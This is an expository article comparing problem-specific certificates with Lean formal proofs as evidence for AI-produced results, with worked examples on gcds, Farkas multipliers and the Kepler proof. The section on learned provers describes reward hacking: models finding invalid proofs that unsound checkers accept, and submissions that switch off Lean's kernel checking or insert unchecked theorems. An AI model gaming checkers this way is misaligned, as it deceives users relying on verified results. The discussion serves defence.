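# Special-purpose certificates and general formal proofs as outputs of AI provers

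## Certificates, formal proofs and the four measures used to compare them

Machine-learning models now produce many mathematical and computational results, including factorisations, counterexamples, solutions to graph problems and proofs of previously open conjectures. A trained model is a very large collection of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers whether a particular answer is right. The practical question is therefore what a model should output with its claim so that a person who does not trust the model can still accept the result.

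The model can supply either a certificate or a formal proof. A certificate is data, specific to one kind of problem, that lets a simple program confirm the answer. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed logic in which a program can check every step. Software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), and AI developers favour Lean. Lean's home page lists, among recent news, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic and a refutation from OpenAI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain search problems must take to solve.

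### Certificates and checkers

The idea of a certificate is much older than machine learning. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), the survey that supplies most of the vocabulary, traces it to al-Khwarizmi, who described a partial check on the result of a multiplication. An ordinary program that computes a function f takes an input x and returns an output y, but the user has no way of knowing whether y equals f(x). A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, which the survey also calls a witness. A small separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects.

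A graph is bipartite if one can colour its nodes red and blue so that every edge joins a red node to a blue one. An ordinary program that tests for this answers only yes or no, which gives the user no evidence that the answer is correct. When the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. When the answer is no, the program returns a cycle with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate along a cycle, so on an odd cycle the last node would have the same colour as the first, to which it is joined, and no valid colouring can exist. The checker confirms that the listed edges belong to the graph, form a cycle and are odd in number.

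Bipartite graphs are easy to recognise anyway. Certificates are more useful where finding the answer takes a complicated program. A matching in a graph is a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint, and finding the largest possible matching takes an intricate algorithm, which Edmonds published in 1965. The certificate that a matching M is as large as possible gives every node a whole-number label, in such a way that each edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. Write nᵢ for the number of nodes with label i. A matching can use each node labelled 1 at most once, and every other edge in it uses up two nodes with the same label, so for any matching

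|M| ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

If M reaches this bound, no larger matching exists. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher built, the matching program is 280 lines long and its checker is 26.

McConnell and colleagues wanted certificates for ordinary software to guard against bugs. An algorithm can be proved correct while the code that implements it is wrong. Asked to minimise x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, Mathematica 4.2 returned 2, although no number satisfies both conditions. One version of the Pentium chip got divisions wrong because of an incomplete lookup table. Testing helps only on inputs whose correct output is already known, and in 2010 formally proving a complex C++ or Java program correct was beyond the state of the art. A certificate avoids both difficulties because it proves only that a particular output y is correct for a particular input x,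 and leaves open whether the program is correct in general.

More formally, let ψ(x, y) stand for "y is a correct answer for x", and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker is supposed to perform. The witness property is the theorem

for all x, y and w: W(x, y, w) implies ψ(x, y).

McConnell and colleagues also require that W be trivial to decide and that the witness property have a simple proof, though they admit they cannot make either requirement mathematically precise. Dropping either one allows useless certificates. If w is a complete record of the program's run and W tests whether the record is faithful, W is easy to decide, but proving the witness property amounts to proving the whole program correct, which nobody could do. If W is simply ψ, the witness property is trivial to prove, but the checker has to solve the original problem again. They concede that where to draw the line between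 these extremes is a matter of taste.

A checker is sound if it accepts no false claim, whatever evidence it receives. It is complete if every true claim of the given kind has evidence that it accepts. The user needs only soundness, because a sound checker that is incomplete leaves some true answers without support but still accepts no false ones. For example, a user given an odd cycle as evidence that a graph is not bipartite only has to see why the cycle rules out a two-colouring. A separate theorem, that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, matters to whoever writes the program that must find one.

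### Formal proofs, proof terms and kernels

A certificate format serves one kind of problem. A formal proof can support any provable statement that its logic can express. Here is a small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exact ⟨n, by lia⟩
```

The first two lines state that for every natural number n there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The third line sets k to n and uses `lia` to prove the remaining equation. `lia` is a tactic, a program that constructs pieces of proof, and it handles linear arithmetic on integers. From these instructions Lean produces a proof term, an explicit expression in its core language. Lean's logic treats each statement as a type, much like the types for integers and strings in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The Rocq manual defines proof terms in the same way.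 The kernel, a comparatively small program at the centre of the proof assistant, checks that the term has the type given by the statement.

Only the kernel has to be correct for this to work. If `lia` has a bug and produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects the term. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing a Lean checker, calls this principle by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, one can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the program that checks its result. The search can therefore use any method, including a language model, which in this respect is another heuristic. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a project that constructs infinite counterexamples in algebra, treats its enumeration, heuristics and Python code as untrusted. They may miss a result or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

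A proof also rests on axioms, statements that the logic accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and records which axioms each theorem depends on. Gaps in a proof also appear in this record. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing argument, the theorem depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. According to the Lean manual, a few other axioms mark proofs that depend on the entire compiler as well as the much smaller kernel.

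*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, a rough, second-hand figure. A kernel of that size is much larger than a 26-line matching checker, but it is far smaller than the automation around it and still manageable for one determined person. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of programs that check Lean proofs, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of others, in languages including Rust, COBOL and TeX. The official kernel rejected every invalid proof in the test suite, while nine of the other entries accepted at least one.

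The two kinds of evidence overlap. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying, slowing it by only a constant factor, if there is a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program's text, the formal proof, and a record of the run, and the checker combines a proof checker with an interpreter. They concede that the construction is impractical, since certificates are attractive precisely when such a proof is out of reach. But it shows that the two kinds of evidence differ in where the general argument is kept. For bipartite graphs, a person proves the witness property once and each certificate contains only the details of one graph, whereas a formal proof includes its whole argument, down to library theorems and axioms. In intermediate approaches, someone proves a checker correct inside a proof assistant and then runs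 it there, so that each accepted certificate yields a theorem.

### Four measures

One measure is how much computation and human work it takes to produce a certificate or proof. The computation includes the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and also the training if the developers trained the model for this task. The human work includes stating the problem, steering the search and repairing the output. For conventional programs, McConnell and colleagues found that the extra computation needed to produce a certificate varies widely. Certificates for matchings need almost none, because the best algorithm produces them anyway. Certifying whether a graph can be drawn without crossings slows the program by a factor of 2 to 10. For deciding whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two nodes, the best certifying algorithm they knew took time quadratic in the size of the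 graph, while a program that gives only the answer takes linear time.

Checking requirements are the time and memory a checker uses and the size of the evidence. Every checker in the survey runs in time proportional to the combined length of x, y and w. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives an idea of the upper range for Lean. Mathlib is the community's library of formal mathematics, and the file containing all of it has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check it, while the fastest checker on the list needs 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes. The times come from instruction counts at a fixed rate, which makes them comparable across machines. Checking time therefore depends on the checker as well as the proof, in this case by a factor of 32.

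Coverage is the range of claims for which a format offers evidence of practical size. The size requirement can narrow this range considerably. If a yes-or-no question has certificates for both answers, and their length and checking time grow only polynomially with the input, then the question lies in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems with short, quickly checkable evidence for "yes" and for "no" respectively. McConnell and colleagues show this in a two-line argument. Most complexity theorists believe that many important questions lie outside that overlap. One example is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. A satisfying assignment is short, but evidence that none exists may have to be enormous. Several colleagues suggested that the survey admit only short certificates, but McConnell and his co-authors refused because certificates had already confirmed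 optimal solutions to NP-complete problems in practice.

Formal proofs reach much further. The three-line theorem above covers infinitely many values of n, which no list of checked instances could do. However, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. A more common obstacle is that somebody must first express the subject in the proof assistant's language. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip-design project in which Lean checks the step from specification to design files, while two later steps rely on a different kind of automatic equivalence check. As of August 2026, there was no publicly available general tool for importing Verilog, the language of those later steps, into Lean.

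The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted claim to be true. For a certificate, that means the witness property, the checker's code, the compiler and hardware beneath it, and the assurance that the checker reads the original input. Without that assurance, a checker for sorting programs might look only at whether the output is in order, and so pass a program that discarded half the list. For a formal proof, the trusted base contains the logic, the kernel, the axioms, the hardware and the statement. Certificates have an advantage here, because a checker for graph matchings, for example, fixes the meaning of its claims once, and each new claim changes only the graph. Each formal proof has its own statement, which may depend on many layers of definitions and may not mean what readers think it means. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* reduces human review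 to whether the proof checked and whether the statement is the intended one.

Each measure should separate one-time effort from the effort each claim takes. If building a checker or a library takes effort F and each claim takes a further c, then the average effort for N claims is F/N + c per claim. For certificates F is usually small, but every new kind of problem requires it again. Mathlib, at over a million lines, has a huge F, but volunteers have largely done that work already, and a new problem in an area the library covers needs only a statement and a proof. On this count, certificates are better for many claims of one kind, and the library is better when the claims are of many different kinds.

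### When the prover is a trained model

McConnell and colleagues list resistance to tampering among the advantages of certificates. If someone has tampered with the program but a sound checker accepts its output, the result is still correct. With ordinary software, even a slightly unsound checker does fairly well, because bugs are accidental and unlikely to produce the particular kind of malformed certificate that the checker wrongly accepts.

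By contrast, learned provers, including self-proving models trained to output a certificate with each answer, may produce invalid proofs that the checker accepts. If training rewards the model whenever the checker accepts, or a user prompts it to keep trying until something passes, the process favours whatever passes, valid or not. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a presentation by Lean's creator, says that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." That is a slogan, and how often it comes true is an empirical question, but the mechanism is clear enough to justify care in advance.

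The matching checker shows what such a shortcut could look like. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) point out in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* that a published version of it never tested whether M was a matching. Suppose the graph is a triangle, all three nodes are labelled 1, and M contains all three edges. The remaining tests pass, because every edge touches a node labelled 1 and the bound of 3 equals the number of edges in M. But a matching in a triangle can have at most one edge. A buggy implementation of Edmonds's algorithm is unlikely to produce this output, but a system that searches for accepted outputs could find it in a few tries. Mehlhorn recalls in his lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that until 2011, when asked who checks the checkers, he answered that they are so simple. He and his colleagues have since proved several of them correct in Isabelle.

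Proof assistants have more places to attack. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents an independent Lean kernel written in Lean, observes that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible, which is also where test suites are thin. A submission can also bypass the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which models submit Lean proofs of conjectures, describes a setting that turns off kernel checking and code that adds a theorem to Lean's records unchecked. The Lean manual accordingly distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This classification is a rule about how much protection to use and implies nothing about the model's intent.

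The manual recommends a tool named Comparator for guarding against malicious proofs. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which isolates the submitted code from the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submission proves the same statement using only permitted axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool can also run a second, independently written kernel, so a false proof would have to get past both.

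## Greatest common divisors: a small model trained to output its own certificate

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without remainder. For 240 and 46 it is 2. Suppose a model outputs this answer together with two more integers, −9 and 47. The checker then has two things to confirm:

- 2 divides both numbers, since 240 = 2 · 120 and 46 = 2 · 23.
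- −9 · 240 + 47 · 46 = −2160 + 2162 = 2.

The first line shows that 2 is a common divisor, and the second shows that no larger one exists. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides every sum of their multiples. The second line expresses 2 as such a sum, so every common divisor of 240 and 46 divides 2 and cannot exceed it. Mathematicians call −9 and 47 Bézout coefficients, and every pair of positive whole numbers has them.

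The checker needs both tests, because 1 divides 240 and 46 but is not their greatest common divisor, and 10 equals 240 − 5 · 46 but does not divide 46. In the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) gives the rule that the checker accepts y if y = z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ and y divides both x₁ and x₂. Read literally, this rule also accepts −2 as the gcd of 240 and 46, with coefficients 9 and −47. The checker therefore has to require a positive y, or the output format has to rule out a negative one.

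Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until a division comes out even. The extended version also writes each remainder as a combination of the two original numbers:

| Division | Remainder as a combination |
|---|---|
| 240 = 5 · 46 + 10 | 10 = 1 · 240 − 5 · 46 |
| 46 = 4 · 10 + 6 | 6 = −4 · 240 + 21 · 46 |
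| 10 = 1 · 6 + 4 | 4 = 5 · 240 − 26 · 46 |
| 6 = 1 · 4 + 2 | 2 = −9 · 240 + 47 · 46 |

The next division, 4 = 2 · 2, leaves no remainder, so the last row contains the answer and its certificate.

### What makes a model self-proving

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to produce this kind of output. The experiment illustrates a general theory, and the 2025 NeurIPS conference version of the paper is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

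They call the checker a verifier and allow it to exchange messages with the model. The model receives an input x and outputs an answer y. Over one or more rounds the verifier V sends a query and the model replies, and at the end V accepts or rejects. This is an interactive proof, a protocol from the 1980s in which a weak, trusted program examines the claims of a powerful, untrusted one. V may make random choices, so its guarantees are probabilities. Write F(x) for the correct answer. V is sound with error s if

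for every input x, every answer y ≠ F(x) and every prover: Pr[V accepts] ≤ s.

"Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power and a copy of V's code. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that V accepts when the input x is drawn from a fixed distribution μ and the model supplies both the answer and the replies. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

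Soundness is a property of the verifier that is proved mathematically and holds for each input separately, whereas verifiability is an average over μ for one model, estimated by testing. On inputs unlike those in μ, the model may fail far more often, but V will still reject wrong answers. A β-self-proving model must also be correct on at least a fraction β − s of inputs, because V accepts wrong answers on at most a fraction s of them.

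The gcd case is the simplest instance. The model sends one message containing the coefficients, V sends no queries, and s is 0. The interactive proof is then an ordinary certificate, and an accepted answer is certainly correct.

A rejection is harder to interpret, because the model may have given a wrong answer or the right answer with wrong coefficients. The user can run the model again, but its average success rate does not show whether it can ever prove the answer for this pair.

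### The experiment

François Charton had already shown that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to output gcds. Amit and colleagues scaled his set-up down to fit on a single GPU. Their model has 6.3 million parameters, which is very small by 2024 standards. They drew the inputs from 1 to 10,000 on a log-uniform distribution, which favors small numbers, so about half of the inputs are below 100. A success rate under this distribution is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles pairs of four-digit numbers.

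The model reads and writes numbers in base 210. Charton had found that transformers first learn the divisors of the base, and 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 has four different prime factors. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 bases to see whether the base also matters for certificates. Bases with more prime factors gave higher verifiability, though only by a few percentage points.

Transcript learning, the first of two training methods, trains the model to predict records of accepted interactions token by token. Here, each record contains the inputs, the gcd and the coefficients that Euclid's algorithm finds. The model saw about a million training examples roughly a hundred times each. Bézout coefficients are not unique (14 and −73 also work for 240 and 46), and the verifier accepts any valid pair, so how often the model reproduces the recorded pair is a lower bound on its verifiability.

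The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no recorded certificates. The model generates an answer and coefficients, the verifier checks them, and the training program adjusts the parameters only if the verifier accepts. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues started with a model that had already reached 40% through transcript learning.

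They tested on 1,000 pairs held out of the training data. The table adds the rates of correct answers from Paradise's slides.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct with a valid certificate | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none given | not stated |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% | 100,000 |
| Verifier feedback, starting from 40% | not stated | 79.3% | 4 million |
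| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% | 100,000 |

The paper rounds the last success rate to 96%. For verifier feedback, its results table gives 78.3% while the text gives 79.3%, a difference too small to matter with 1,000 test pairs.

In the transcript row, the model gave the right gcd without a valid certificate on 38.5% of pairs, so the certificate was much harder to learn than the answer. This is unsurprising because the last digits of two base-210 numbers reveal common factors such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, while the coefficients depend on the whole chain of divisions. Verifier feedback nearly doubled the success rate but took 40 times as many iterations as transcript learning.

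Adding intermediate steps to the training text made the largest difference. In this variant, the text includes the first T steps of Euclid's algorithm before the final coefficients. For 240 and 46, with T = 2, it would show roughly the first two rows of the table and then skip to −9 and 47. The model also writes out these steps when it answers, but the verifier receives only the final pair.

The trained models succeed more often than they could by only carrying out Euclid's algorithm for up to T steps, which would solve only pairs that need at most T steps. Amit and colleagues estimated the share of such pairs from 100,000 samples, and the models' success rate exceeded it at every cutoff T. They conclude that the models generalise beyond the steps shown, but the result doesn't establish what the models compute for the remaining pairs.

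### Harder problems since 2024

By March 2026, Paradise, one of the four researchers behind the experiment, was presenting it to students under the heading "Ancient Experiments". Researchers have used the training method much more widely than the gcd model. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train Tülu 3, a family of language models. At 8 billion parameters, this approach beat a rival training method on two sets of mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. Others have since applied it to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. In their own account of the lineage, Amit and colleagues describe all this as verifier feedback with some additions.

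Most of this work rewards models for passing a verifier but doesn't guarantee that the verifier accepts only correct answers. Paradise acknowledges in the slides that "So far, Verifiers have rarely been provably sound". A typical reward for a mathematics problem compares the model's final answer with a stored one. That works in training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer. Weak verifiers also distort training. If the gcd verifier had accepted −2, training would have rewarded −2 as well. Paradise lists "verifier hacking" among the possible results of training against a verifier that is sound only on average.

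Language models that write Lean proofs fit the original definition, with Lean as the verifier. Other researchers have worked on the range of claims a verifier can handle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) observes that self-proving models concentrate on computations for which interactive proofs already exist, and it extends such proofs to computations that consult an outside source of answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) deals with statistical claims about a model as a whole. Its proof requires only a limited number of runs of the model, so the owner can produce it directly without training the model as a prover.

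Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace the verifier program with a person, who may make mistakes. They treat soundness against every prover separately from the rate at which true claims are accepted, and they bound the probability of ever accepting a false claim. The bound requires knowing how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. For a gcd, the check never passes a false claim if it is carried out correctly. For a conference schedule with J requirements, checking one at random is guaranteed only a 1/J chance of exposing a conflict. For open-ended questions, both error rates may be unknown. In simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, a second language model acted as the verifier. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

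### The same claim in Lean

With the methods of Amit and colleagues, each kind of problem needs its own trained model as well as its own verifier. Lean is a single verifier for many kinds, and in it the gcd example takes one line:

```
theorem gcd_example : Nat.gcd 240 46 = 2 := by decide
```

The statement is everything before `:=`. The proof is `decide`, a tactic that evaluates a yes-or-no question and turns the result into a proof. Neither contains Bézout coefficients, because Lean recomputes the gcd. Its official kernel has a built-in routine for gcds of natural numbers. Euclid's algorithm is so fast that repeating the computation is not a problem here.

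Lean can also express the argument behind the certificate, for all numbers at once:

```
theorem gcd_of_bezout (a b d : Nat) (u v : Int)
    (ha : d ∣ a) (hb : d ∣ b) (h : u * a + v * b = d) :
    Nat.gcd a b = d
```

This is the statement of the witness property, with `∣` for "divides". The proof takes a few lines. The gcd of a and b divides both of them, so by `h` it divides d. By `ha` and `hb`, d divides the gcd, and two natural numbers that divide each other are equal. Once proved, the statement can be applied to any coefficients a model supplies, such as −9 and 47. Mathlib's arithmetic tactic `norm_num` has proved gcd facts by computing the coefficients and passing them to a similar lemma.

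The Lean proof has a larger trusted base than the certificate. A user of the certificate has to trust a few lines of integer arithmetic and the short argument about common divisors. A user of the Lean proof has to trust Lean's logic, its kernel, including the built-in arithmetic, and the meaning of `Nat.gcd`. Lean defines `Nat.gcd` as Euclid's procedure, and separate library theorems, which the kernel also checks, establish that the result is the greatest common divisor. The definition also sets `Nat.gcd 0 0` to 0, although 0 and 0 have no greatest common divisor in the literal sense, because every number divides 0.

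The Lean proof is longer, but writing it forces the author to be exact. In the theorem above, d is a natural number, so the false answer −2 cannot be stated. If d were an arbitrary integer, the proof would fail until someone added a condition excluding negative values. Lean can also prove that n and n + 1 have gcd 1 for every n, and it can use a gcd as one step of a longer proof. Someone who only wants the gcds of particular pairs needs none of this, except perhaps a single proof that the checker's rule is right.

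### Euclid's algorithm needs no model

Someone who wants a certificate doesn't need the model, because Euclid's algorithm can produce the same certificates the model learned from. For numbers up to 10,000, the algorithm takes at most 20 divisions and always finds valid coefficients. The best model needed about 100 million training samples and still failed on roughly one pair in thirty. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to output a certificate along with its answer, and that intermediate steps help it greatly. It provides no evidence that a model can find certificates that are hard to find with ordinary programs.

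Amit and colleagues tested only one skill and expect harder ones to bring further difficulties in training. Transcript learning in particular needs a supply of valid certificates, and for a hard problem there may be no fast program to produce them. In such cases, they suggest choosing the certificate first and then constructing a problem that it solves. These problems would have to be distributed like the ones users will later ask about.

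## Infeasible linear inequalities: Farkas multipliers

To show that a system of inequalities has a solution, one can simply write the solution down. To show that it has none, one has to rule out infinitely many points at once. For linear inequalities, which only add up constant multiples of the unknowns, a short list of numbers is enough. Take the system

- x + y ≤ 2
- −x + 2y ≤ −1
- −y ≤ −1

Multiplying the last inequality by 3 and adding all three gives 0 ≤ −2, because the x terms cancel, the y coefficients add up to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, and the right-hand sides add up to 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. Any point that satisfied all three inequalities would also satisfy this sum, so no such point exists, and the multipliers (1, 1, 3) are the certificate.

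### Farkas' lemma

Write a system of m inequalities in n unknowns as Ax ≤ b, where A holds the coefficients, one row per inequality, and b the right-hand sides. The result named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas is that

no real x satisfies Ax ≤ b exactly when some y ≥ 0 has yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The vector y contains one multiplier per inequality. The condition yᵀA = 0 means that the unknowns cancel, and yᵀb < 0 means that the weighted right-hand sides add up to a negative number.

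Soundness needs only one direction of the lemma. Suppose that such a y exists and that some x solves the system. Inequalities still hold after being multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added together, so yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb. But the left side is 0 and the right side is negative, so no such x can exist, which is the witness property for Farkas multipliers.

The argument fails if a multiplier is negative. The inequalities x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 have many solutions, yet the multipliers 1 and −1 combine them into 0 ≤ −1. A checker that doesn't test the signs would accept these multipliers as a certificate of infeasibility.

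Conversely, every unsolvable system has suitable multipliers, so this form of certificate is complete. One proof uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time. To remove x, the method pairs every inequality that bounds x from above with every one that bounds it from below, scales each pair so that x cancels, and adds the two. Inequalities without x stay as they are. The new system has a solution exactly when the old one does, because a value for x exists whenever each lower bound is at most each upper bound. Once all the unknowns are gone, only comparisons between numbers remain, and if the original system had no solution, one of them must be false. Every step adds nonnegative multiples of earlier inequalities, so the false comparison is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the original ones.

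In the example, adding the first two inequalities removes x and gives 3y ≤ 1. Adding 3 times −y ≤ −1 then gives 0 ≤ −2, so the multipliers are (1, 1, 3).

Elimination can roughly square the number of inequalities with each unknown it removes, so large problems need other methods, such as the simplex algorithm. These methods usually produce the multipliers as a by-product. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) shows that when one solver for quadratic problems with linear constraints gets stuck on an infeasible problem, numbers it has already computed are the Farkas multipliers.

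### Checking the multipliers

The checker computes n + 1 weighted sums, one for each column of A and one for b. Each sum has m terms, so this takes m(n + 1) multiplications and (m − 1)(n + 1) additions. The checker then tests that the m multipliers are nonnegative, the n column sums are zero and the sum for b is negative. The example needs 9 multiplications, 6 additions and 6 tests.

Many of the multipliers can be zero. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), which uses Farkas certificates to verify neural networks, proves that an infeasible system in n unknowns needs at most n + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities it has. An infeasible system with a million inequalities in ten unknowns therefore has a certificate that uses at most eleven of the inequalities, and the checker can skip the rest.

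These counts assume exact arithmetic, whereas most solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose the system is 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1, and the solver returns 0.3333333333 and 1 instead of 1/3 and 1. The sum is then

−0.0000000001x ≤ −0.6666666667,

which is no contradiction, since x = 10¹⁰ satisfies it.

The checker would be unsound if it treated tiny coefficients as zero. For example, the inequality −x ≤ −1 has the solution x = 1. Multiplying it by 10⁻¹⁰ gives −10⁻¹⁰x ≤ −10⁻¹⁰. If the checker rounded the coefficient of x to zero but required only that the right-hand side be negative, it would accept this as proof that no solution exists. This flaw, like the gap in the matching checker, would matter most with a learned prover.

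The solver's output therefore has to become exact fractions or integers before the checker sees it. One way is to keep only the solver's choice of inequalities and solve for their multipliers exactly. Another uses known bounds on the unknowns. If x ≤ 10 also belongs to the system above, adding 10⁻¹⁰ times this bound cancels the leftover x and raises the right-hand side by only 10⁻⁹. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, a work on packings of balls with several hundred linear programs, uses bounds in this way and so does not have to trust the commercial software that solved them. (A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Multipliers can certify such a value too, because they can prove that no solution does better.)

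### From multipliers to a Lean proof

In Lean, the example takes one tactic:

```
example (x y : ℚ) (h1 : x + y ≤ 2)
    (h2 : -x + 2*y ≤ -1) (h3 : -y ≤ -1) : False := by
  linarith
```

The statement is that the three hypotheses contradict each other for rational x and y. According to its documentation, Mathlib's *linarith* first moves everything to the left, which gives x + y − 2 ≤ 0, −x + 2y + 1 ≤ 0 and −y + 1 ≤ 0. It also adds the fact −1 < 0. An untrusted search program, called an oracle in the documentation, then looks for natural numbers by which to multiply these inequalities so that the left-hand sides sum to zero. At least one strict inequality must have a nonzero multiplier. Here the multipliers are 1, 1 and 3 for the three hypotheses, in order, and 2 for −1 < 0.

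According to Mathlib's *Deriving a proof of false*, `linarith` turns these four numbers into a proof by first having another tactic, usually `ring`, prove that the weighted sum equals zero. It then combines the inequalities using small lemmas such as "if a ≤ 0 and b < 0, then a + b < 0" to prove that the same sum is less than zero. Together these give 0 < 0, and the result is an ordinary proof term that the kernel checks. `linarith` builds a new proof for every certificate instead of using reflection, in which a checker proved correct once runs inside the proof assistant.

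According to the documentation, one of the two oracles, an implementation of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, "has bugs". As with any tactic, the bugs don't endanger soundness. Users can also replace the oracle with any function that takes a list of inequalities and returns multipliers, including a learned model. Similar tactics in Rocq extend the idea to polynomial inequalities. Their oracle searches for a way to build −1 from the given inequalities by steps that can only produce nonnegative results.

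`linarith` needs only the rules for adding inequalities, so it does not depend on a formal proof of Farkas' lemma, but several groups have formally proved the lemma. Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann (2019), in *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem*, derived it in Isabelle from a verified simplex algorithm, which either finds a solution or detects that there is none. For Lean, *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (2024) proves several versions over any linearly ordered field, such as the rational or real numbers, and extends the theory to systems with some infinite coefficients. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) explains the geometry for systems of equations Ax = b with x ≥ 0. The columns of A span a cone. Either b lies in the cone, and the entries of x are the weights that combine the columns into b, or a plane through the origin separates b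 from the cone, and the multipliers give the direction perpendicular to that plane.

### 43,078 linear programs in the Kepler proof

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computation, and then led the Flyspeck project, which produced a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes this formal proof, most of which was written in the proof assistant HOL Light.

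The proof reduces all possible counterexamples to 18,762 graphs. For each graph, it derives nonlinear inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy, then replaces the nonlinear quantities with new variables to obtain a linear system. If the linear system has no solution, neither do the nonlinear inequalities. For about half of the graphs, the linear system did have solutions, because the replacement had lost too much information. The project split these systems into the cases x ≤ a and x ≥ a, for a suitable variable x and constant a. In the end there were 43,078 linear programs.

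Flyspeck found the multipliers with GLPK, a free floating-point solver, and repaired them with a method by Alexey Solovyev and Hales. A small system shows how this works:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, 5 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10.

If the second inequality has multiplier 1, the first needs multiplier 1/1.42 = 0.70422… to cancel y exactly. The repaired certificate uses 0.704, which leaves 0.00032y, and cancels this remainder with 0.00032 times the bound y ≥ 0. A small multiple of x ≤ 10 corrects for rounding in the x terms. The coefficients of x and y in the sum are then exactly zero, which leaves 0 ≤ −0.2974. Multiplying all the multipliers by a power of ten makes them integers.

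HOL Light verified all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours on a 2.4 GHz computer, or roughly 1.25 seconds each, not counting the time to find the multipliers. Verifying the proof's nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

A standalone checker could have done the arithmetic faster, but it would have established only that 43,078 particular systems have no solution. Flyspeck also had to prove that each system follows from the properties of a supposed counterexample. HOL Light checked this step too, including the rounding of irrational coefficients such as √2 to decimals. The completeness of the list of graphs came from a separate proof in Isabelle, whose statement was translated into HOL Light by hand. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* calls this translation the project's greatest vulnerability to error.

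### Whole-number solutions and VIPR

The inequalities 3x ≥ 1 and 3x ≤ 2 have real solutions, such as x = 1/2, but no integer solution. Farkas multipliers cannot prove that there is no integer solution, because by the easy direction of the lemma they would also rule out every real solution, including 1/2. `linarith` fails on this example for the same reason, even when x is an integer, though Lean's `lia` tactic can prove that no integer solution exists.

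Rounding shows that 3x ≥ 1 and 3x ≤ 2 have no common integer solution. Dividing the first inequality by 3 gives x ≥ 1/3, so an integer x must be at least 1. Dividing the second gives x ≤ 2/3, so x must be at most 0, a contradiction.

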